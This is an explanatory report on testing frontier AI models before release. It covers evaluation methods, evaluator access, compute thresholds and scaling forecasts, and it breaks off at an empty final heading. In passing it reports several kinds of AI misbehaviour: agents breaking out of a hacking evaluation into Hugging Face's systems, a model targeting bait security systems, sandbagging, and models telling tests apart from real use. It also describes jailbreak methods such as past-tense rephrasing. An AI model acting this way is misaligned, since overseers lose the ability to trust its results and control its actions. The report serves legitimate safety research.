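# Testing Very Large AI Models Before Release: Methods, Domain-Specific Risks and Measurement Standards

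## What testing before release is and who does it

In pre-deployment testing, testers check an AI model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it to the public. The term also covers tests done during training or before the developer's own staff begin to use the model. The models are general-purpose ones, like those behind ChatGPT, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Testers concentrate on domains where misuse could do great harm, above all biology, chemistry and cyber attack, and on a model's ability to act without supervision. Developers do most of the testing, and private evaluators and government institutes do some, usually by agreement with the developer.

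### How a model comes about

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers inside the function that are set during training rather than written by hand. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters.

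The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on an immense body of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. Throughout training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that can be tested.

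Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. An agent is a model joined to software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line and take many steps towards a goal with little human help. Agents raise new concerns for testers because they can carry out attacks that a chatbot could only describe.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what stops it

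An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a rule for scoring them and a stated property to measure. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable evaluation. Capability evaluations test what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when more than one action is possible. Safeguard evaluations test the protections meant to keep users from getting harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter on the model's output.

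OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example of each from one model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The capability example is ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included the material, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

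To test propensity, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems within reach as bait. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish staged tests from ordinary use, so a zero in a test is weaker evidence than a zero in ordinary use. To test safeguards, OpenAI used jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The importance of the remaining 8.5% depends on how dangerous the model's help would be and whether another filter catches the request. All of these are OpenAI's own measurements.

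Testers may examine either a model or a product, and the difference affects what their results mean. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. OpenAI measured Astra's attack-writing under a restricted form of access meant for cyber defenders, and ordinary customers get a different configuration. Such a result is useful for judging what would happen if the safeguards failed, but much less useful for predicting what a typical user will see. A test of the model alone also doesn't cover everything that other people may later build around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that in late 2024 the best scaffolding from outside developers raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with only minimal scaffolding.

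### The kinds of test

Most evaluations take one of these forms:

- Question sets: the model answers hundreds of questions, and a program or an expert marks the answers against a key or grading guide.
- Agent tasks: the model gets tools and a job of many steps, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer.
- Expert probing: a specialist works with the model at length, on a fixed scenario or towards a broad goal.
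- Human trials, or uplift studies: one group does a task with the model and another without it, and the difference is the uplift.
- Red teaming: testers play the adversary and look for ways round the safeguards.
- Field tests: researchers study the system at work in a real setting.

The labels for types of testing are not settled. UK AISI, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also counts expert probing as red teaming.

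Question sets are quick and cheap to run, but they become unreliable once they leak into training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one attempt to prevent this. The data company Scale AI worked with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, and kept the data out of circulation so that no model would have seen it.

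In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year of work, the UK AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not resemble real use. Red teaming comes closer, but it covers less ground and usually tries each scenario only once. Human trials take too long to run in every domain. The institute therefore tests in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, a second tier adds hand-made prompts and some expert red teaming, which takes another week or two. The third tier, with full red teaming and perhaps a human trial, can take several weeks. The institute presents this approach as a work in progress and acknowledges that the quick tests may produce false negatives. If they miss a danger, the slower tests that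 would have found it are not run.

### From checkpoint to release

OpenAI tested its Astra model at several stages. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused part of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra underwent a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff could use it. This evaluation checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended and could delay internal use. Automated benchmarks followed, then expert-led attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded from these tests that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cyber attack, a level set in advance that requires stronger protections.

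Internal and external red teams then worked on the safeguards. Outside testers often receive early checkpoints with fewer guardrails, according to a paraphrase of OpenAI's policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing site and not a strong source. OpenAI released the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers within days, while the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers.

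OpenAI ran most of these tests itself, which is the usual arrangement. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that companies still do much of the testing internally. This is practical because a developer can test a model during training and fix the problems it finds, but the developer is also judging its own product with a launch date in view. The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without that conflict of interest, and that state bodies can add knowledge of national security threats. It does not claim that they can certify a model as safe, because it considers the science too young.

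### What outside testers get to see

How much an outside tester can learn about a model depends on their access. A tester using the ordinary interface sends prompts and reads replies as any customer would, and cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the ability to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards resolves this. Testers who can read the model's chain of thought may also find signs that it recognised the test or took a shortcut. The fullest access is to the weights, the model's parameters, which allows testers to fine-tune the model or study its internal workings. Companies guard the weights partly because a thief could strip out the safeguards.

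In November 2026 OpenAI began giving some outside organisations more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all private organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with its researchers, depending on the assessment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will search for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them.

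This is much more than the six days on site that outside investigators had after the Hugging Face break-in, but less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

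Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from a publisher whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The article contrasts this with METR's statement in October that outside testers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. The publication terms are better than the critics' summary suggests. According to the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Readers of the eventual reports should at least be able to tell what the assessors could not examine.

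### From 2023 to 2026

Government testing of these models began in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, when Britain's AI Security Institute started its evaluations. Within about a year the institute had published results on four language models, run several pre-deployment tests and begun joint testing with its American counterpart under a memorandum of understanding. After two years it had tested more than 30 systems. Bengio and colleagues recount that during 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it published neither the document nor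 the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). New York followed in November with the first testing programme run by a US state, though according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, its scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly.

### The evaluation gap

Testing institutions have grown faster than the science they rely on. Bengio and colleagues call research into metrics for AI abilities and their real-world effects "immature and fragmented". They also say that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

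Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test by using a shortcut or because the questions were in its training data, and most developers do not track or disclose this overlap. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test directly because the test would involve doing part of the dangerous work. In experiments, models have also sometimes underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

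Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

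The remaining reason is that nobody can list every failure in advance. Researchers have got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Business Standard, Anthropic made the related criticism that single-prompt tests can miss what happens when a user gradually shifts the context over a long conversation.

Shortcuts and leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging or a tester's failure to find the right prompts or tools makes it look less capable. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its own results may understate what models can do. Underestimating a model is the worse error in a safety test, because a high score on a dangerous task is at least a warning that people can investigate, whereas a low score may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough.

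## How model size changes the testing

Model size affects how much effort testers can put into a test. The largest models cost more to run and need more machines, and many testers use them through a hosting company, which may run them differently than the developer does. Size also affects which models get tested, because laws in Europe and the United States use the amount of computation used in training to decide when extra duties apply. Size is much less useful for predicting what a model can do.

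### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters, which are all the numbers it learned in training, or as active parameters, which are the ones it uses for any one token.

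A model can have far more total parameters than active ones. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones for Mistral Large 4, which the French company released in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts, of which four work at each step together with one that is always on.

The total determines how much memory the model needs. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 fill about 1.05 terabytes, far more than a single graphics processor (GPU) can hold. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, which affects speed and cost. Neither number settles how capable the model is. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* printed figures for seven large models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines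 several benchmarks into one index:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 39 | $0.27 |
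| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 38 | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 36 | $0.67 |

A tester can't tell where a model will rank on this list from its parameter count alone. Kimi K3 is almost nine times as large as GLM-5.3-Flash and scores two points higher, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is five times as large as GLM-5.3-Flash and scores six points lower. Larger models usually do better within one developer's family, but these models come from different developers, who used different data and training methods.

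Further training can also change a model's abilities a good deal without changing its size. Mistral AI released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who had tested the preview for dangerous abilities would have had to test the final model as well.

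### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A simple approximation starts from one token passing through the model. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. During training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work again. That makes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for every training token:

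training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, where the active and total parameter counts are the same. For mixture-of-experts models, counting the operations performed means using the active count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the developer's own figure quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Using the total count by mistake would give a figure about eighteen times as high.

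The difference matters in law because the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. With 52 billion active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would exceed that threshold after about 32 trillion training tokens (or 34 trillion with 49 billion, the lower figure in the table). A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would exceed it after only 1.6 trillion. This calculation doesn't establish how many tokens Mistral AI used, but 32 trillion would not be unusual. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that each trained on 36 trillion.

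The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Lautier reports that Mistral AI used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, a round number chosen for the example, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 30 days. Mistral Large 4 could therefore plausibly be above that threshold, though news.at found nothing in the company's documents about how the law classifies it.

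Both formulas for counting operations leave out the computation that relates each token to the text before it. This computation is small for short texts but grows with their length, and it can be a substantial part of the total in an agent task that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What a test costs

Suppose a tester runs Mistral Large 4 ten times on each of 500 agent tasks, because a single attempt can fail by chance. If each attempt uses 2 million tokens, the test uses 10 billion tokens and costs about $21,000 at Mistral AI's listed price of $2.10 per million output tokens. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens, the test uses 500 billion and costs about $1.05 million.

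Real bills will differ from this sum because it prices every token as output. An agent also rereads its own record at each step, and that text costs $0.70 per million tokens, or $0.07 if the provider has it stored. Prices also change, and Tom's Hardware reported a 50% launch discount in October. The price per token doesn't determine the cost of a task, because models need different numbers of tokens to finish one. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task than its rivals. GLM-5.3 costs fifteen times as much per index task as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although the two have about the same number of active parameters.

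Even the expensive test would take only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or half a percent of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer can afford this, but an outside evaluator who wants to test a dozen models in several domains will often have to reduce the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the tokens allowed for each attempt. Fewer tasks and attempts make the score less certain, and a tighter token limit can hide an ability that appears only when the model works for longer.

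*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost when they choose the number of items and trials. It leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computation still counts as good practice. This is a serious gap for expensive agent tests, because two testers can run nominally the same evaluation on budgets that differ fifty-fold and have no agreed rule for comparing their scores.

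### The same weights on different machines

To test an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, a tester has to run it or pay a provider to run it. Each provider makes choices that can change the score, starting with numerical precision. Developers often train with 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and a provider can round the parameters to 4 bits each to save memory and run the model faster. According to Lautier, this reduces the weights of Mistral Large 4 to about 610 gigabytes. Mistral AI recommends four data-centre GPUs to run them.

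Rounding affects some tasks more than others. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the notes to a 4-bit version of the company's earlier 675-billion-parameter model, reports a drop in performance on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and a slight drop on images. The company suspects that performance on images fell because it had used mainly text to calibrate the rounding. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide*, the instructions for a popular program that runs such models, therefore recommends the 4-bit version only below 64,000 tokens and the 8-bit version up to 256,000. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* gives the same warning about long texts for a 119-billion-parameter model.

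This is a particular problem for safety testing. A short chemistry question might get the same answer from either version, but a hacking task that involves reading a lot of code could go much worse at 4 bits. The tester would then be reporting results for a weaker model than an attacker with better hardware could run. These warnings come from developers, not from controlled comparisons, so a tester can't use them to work out how many points a particular score would lose.

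Compression could let people run a very large model on their own computers, where no provider can filter their requests. Lautier describes compressed versions of Mistral Large 4, made by another company, Unsloth, that take up 302 to 378 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 233 gigabytes at 1 bit. These are small enough to run on an expensive desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability survives the compression, so an evaluation of the full model can't settle what someone could do with a compressed version.

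Precision is only one source of variation. A provider may limit the context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to less than the million tokens that Mistral Large 4 allows, so an agent on a long task loses its early notes. The software that runs the model may format the conversation differently from how it was formatted in training, cut answers short or fail to recognise a request to use a tool. These faults can look like a lack of ability. For example, if the model issues the right command but the software doesn't execute it, the scoring program records a failure. Before a large test, it makes sense to run a few tasks with scores published by the developer and to read the transcripts of the failures. The report should name the provider, the precision, the software version and the context limit, because without these details another tester can't tell whether a different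 score came from the model or from the host.

Filters in a hosted service can have a much larger effect. In Artificial Analysis's results for CyberGym-E2E-AA, a hacking test, Mistral Large 4 scored 82% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. The results include a note that Astra declined some tasks. The zero almost certainly reflects the public version's refusals, because Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

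### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

If developers could predict dangerous abilities from smaller models, they could prepare the tests and safeguards before the expensive training run began. Part of this prediction works well. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as training compute grows. In a common form of this scaling law,

loss ≈ E + a × compute^(−b)

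where E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to a series of small training runs. They then extend the curve to the large one.

But loss doesn't measure anything people would want or fear from a model, and the hard step is predicting task success from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which only a minority of scaling laws for task scores held beyond the data used to fit them. It also cites an earlier study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

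An older dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones did well, with little in between, and called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right half the time will succeed about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

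That reply explains many of the curves, but it should only partly reassure a safety tester. A computer attack either works or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. And if every small model scores zero, the tester has no trend to extrapolate to larger models, whatever the cause.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this last problem. They make each task easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. In one version the model sees the first part of the solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third version needs no text in the model's prompt and instead lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. With enough help even small models get some answers right, and their scores rise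 smoothly as the hints grow. The researchers then fit one equation to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A and B are the upper and lower limits of that curve, and F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task. The equation treats help and scale as interchangeable at a fixed rate, β₁ to β₂. The researchers predict how a larger model will do without help by putting in its C and setting H to zero.

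The researchers tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on a set of school mathematics problems until training reached about 10^22 FLOP. An equation fitted only to models of up to 10^20 FLOP still predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and by 12 even after the researchers added models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, using hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

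This is probably the most useful advance for safety testing, because it addresses the case in which a dangerous ability hasn't appeared yet. However, the largest Delphi model used only a hundredth of the computation at which the EU's duties begin. The tests were mathematics and exam questions with known solutions, and nobody should write down a worked solution for a biological weapon. The researchers also only expect, and haven't shown, that the method will extend to long agent tasks.

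Other methods do well when developers control the whole series of models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a paper from Apple, predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, because some abilities level off or decline as models grow. The network learns from the histories of open models and predicts later accuracy from the scores and losses so far. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. A developer could use such a forecast during training to decide which checkpoint to evaluate fully.

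Outside testers can do little of this. They rarely have the smaller models from the same series, and comparing public models mixes the effect of size with differences in data and training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scores can look more predictable than they otherwise would if developers train their models on material close to the test. Mistral Large 4 gained 13 points in three weeks of reinforcement learning, which suggests that even a developer's good forecast from pre-training can miss later changes.

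### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations and to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. It was first set in a federal executive order that has since been revoked, and California and New York have adopted it in their laws on advanced models.

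Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies could help check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because computation costs money, the threshold mostly spares small firms. The researchers admit that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability but argue that the alternatives are worse. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to define a level of danger.

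Even that modest use requires a rule for which computation to count. The Commission includes computation used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer threw away. It excludes computation used for evaluations, failed experiments and training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Developers may choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

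Because the count excludes parent models, a small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities by learning from it, a process called distillation, while its own count stays low. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to stay under a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and allowing a model more computation when it answers. None of the legal regimes it surveys attaches a duty to the computation a model uses when answering.

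The clearest example, from Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, is DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, but matched the reported performance of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The paper also claims that agents can use far more computation than training does. This can be true of all of a model's users together but hardly of a single task, since by the approximation above, Mistral Large 4 would have to generate nearly 100 trillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP.

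A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only a few models soon covers many. Meanwhile, better methods produce the same ability with less compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model of diminishing returns to argue that cheap models will come close to the best ones. If so, limits on compute would no longer prevent many people from getting powerful AI. The AI Act allows updates to its threshold, which can keep it current if regulators act in time. Updates don't help with models like DeepSeek-R1, however, because a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many harmless models.

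The American threshold, by contrast, can miss leading models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put OpenAI's 2025 flagship well above the European threshold but below the American one.

### When the size is secret

That figure for GPT-5 is an outside estimate because OpenAI hasn't published one. Developers of 2026's closed frontier models disclose neither parameter counts nor training compute, and regulators largely depend on what companies choose to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking those reports. Erben and colleagues met the same lack of disclosure in 2025, when DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to share details of its training.

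A tester of a closed model therefore has to plan without these numbers. The tester can estimate the cost of a full test from the price list and a short trial run, use the developer's earlier models as a rough baseline, and record how many tokens each attempt used. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will offer to users, and that evaluators test dangerous abilities at that budget and at smaller ones. Unlike a parameter count, a tester can set and vary the reasoning budget, which directly affects what a user could get the model to do.

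## From a feared harm to a test

Testers begin by writing a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. They do this because how much help a user could get depends on who the user is and what they want to do. "Terrorists might use AI" is too vague to test, but if the concern is that one person with a basic biology education could use a chatbot to make a known pathogen, testers know which questions to ask, how much knowledge to assume and what to compare the result with.

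### Choosing the harm and the actor

Developers leave most harms out of this process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to the harm. The harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if the same people couldn't have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and AI that improves AI.

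Nuclear weapons are not among the tested domains, although OpenAI expects them to be a graver risk than radiological weapons and still trains its models to refuse related requests. Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and classified expertise, and OpenAI argues that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The list of tested domains therefore depends partly on what a private company can measure.

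The choice of actor also changes which tests make sense. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how a model could make cyber attacks worse, either by lowering the barriers for malicious people or by increasing the damage they can do. For a newcomer, a tester can check whether the model explains standard techniques well. A skilled team already knows those techniques and would gain only from help with something it can't do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

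### Breaking the route into steps

OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In plainer words, an attacker has to choose an agent, get hold of it, produce enough of it, put it into a usable form and spread it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the separate chances:

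chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, the whole five-step chain succeeds 33% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 0.95 raises that to 77%, so modest help at every step can more than double the chance of finishing.

The steps in a real chain usually differ in difficulty, so testers look for the ones where people now fail. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the remaining one, so the whole chain succeeds 8% of the time. A model that gave perfect help with the four easy steps would raise the chain's success rate only to 10%, while one that raised the hard step from 10% to 50% would raise it to 41%.

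A test that covers only the easy steps can overstate the danger and also miss an increase in it. In this example, it would suggest an 81% chance of success, ten times the true figure. If a later model helped with the hard step alone, the test score would stay the same while the true chance of success rose fivefold. This matters in practice because the easy steps are often the easiest to test. A question set can cover the choice of an agent, but it can hardly show whether someone is able to keep a culture alive in a laboratory.

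Multiplying the success rates also gives the wrong answer when the steps aren't independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and 80% of attackers succeed at each one. If the same 80% succeed every time, then 80% complete the whole chain. If a different fifth of the attackers fails at each step, nobody does. Real attackers are probably closer to the first case, because skill, money and patience help at every step, so multiplying the average rates will tend to understate how many get through.

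Attackers can also try again. Two attempts at each step raise the chance of success from 80% to 96% per step, and to 82% for the whole chain, as long as the attacker notices the failure and has the means to repeat the step. But some mistakes go unnoticed until the end, and a model that gives confident wrong advice could make such mistakes more common. Testers should therefore include some tasks that run through several steps in sequence, and shouldn't present a product of separate scores as the probability of an attack.

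### Stand-in tasks, baselines and decisions

Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they choose proxy tasks, which are safe but must be hard for the same reasons as the real ones. A volunteer can grow a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one, and a model can attack a practice computer instead of a hospital's. If the hard part is noticing that a laboratory procedure has gone wrong, a question about the correct procedure doesn't test it. Describing a failed experiment without giving the cause, then asking what went wrong, comes closer.

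The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, predicts a real outcome or is only conceptually related to what they want to know. If the link is only conceptual, they should justify it with threat models and expert knowledge. Its guide also warns that choosing to automate marking can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

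A score then needs a baseline. Solving 60% of a set of laboratory problems could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do with a search engine. The date of the baseline matters too. If testers compared each model only with the one before, every release could look like a small step while the total help available kept growing. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, though it gets harder as those tools disappear.

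The last part of the design is a decision rule, written before anyone sees the results. For example, a company could commit to adding protections if novices with the model finish the proxy task at least twice as often as novices with a search engine, and to paying for a larger trial if the difference is smaller. Without such a rule, staff who want to launch a product can usually find a flaw in an unwelcome result.

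OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then makes a holistic judgement from all the evidence. Some judgement is sensible, since a test may turn out to be broken. But *Preparedness Framework* doesn't give the pass marks, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. An outsider can't tell from the framework how far the committee departed from the thresholds.

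### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Most early safety tests were meant to rule out a danger. Testers give the model tasks that are easier than the dangerous one and, if it fails them, conclude that it can't do the dangerous one either. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. These tests take few resources, and the argument is sound if the dangerous task really requires the easier ability and the testers have measured the model's best performance. The second condition is hard to meet. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas ruling out a danger requires an upper bound. The company says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it doesn't give a margin.

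Passing such a test does little to show that a model is dangerous, because a model may know every answer in the textbook and still be unable to work out from a beginner's muddled description why an experiment failed. When a model passes, developers therefore lose their evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need to see it succeed at realistic tasks, or see people succeed with its help, which takes more time and money.

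Astra went through both stages in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model met the threshold. A well-defended browser and operating system are realistic targets that testers can attack safely on their own machines. Nothing equivalent exists for a biological weapon, so a developer may remain at "cannot rule out" for much longer in biology than in cyber security.

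### Where the developers draw the line

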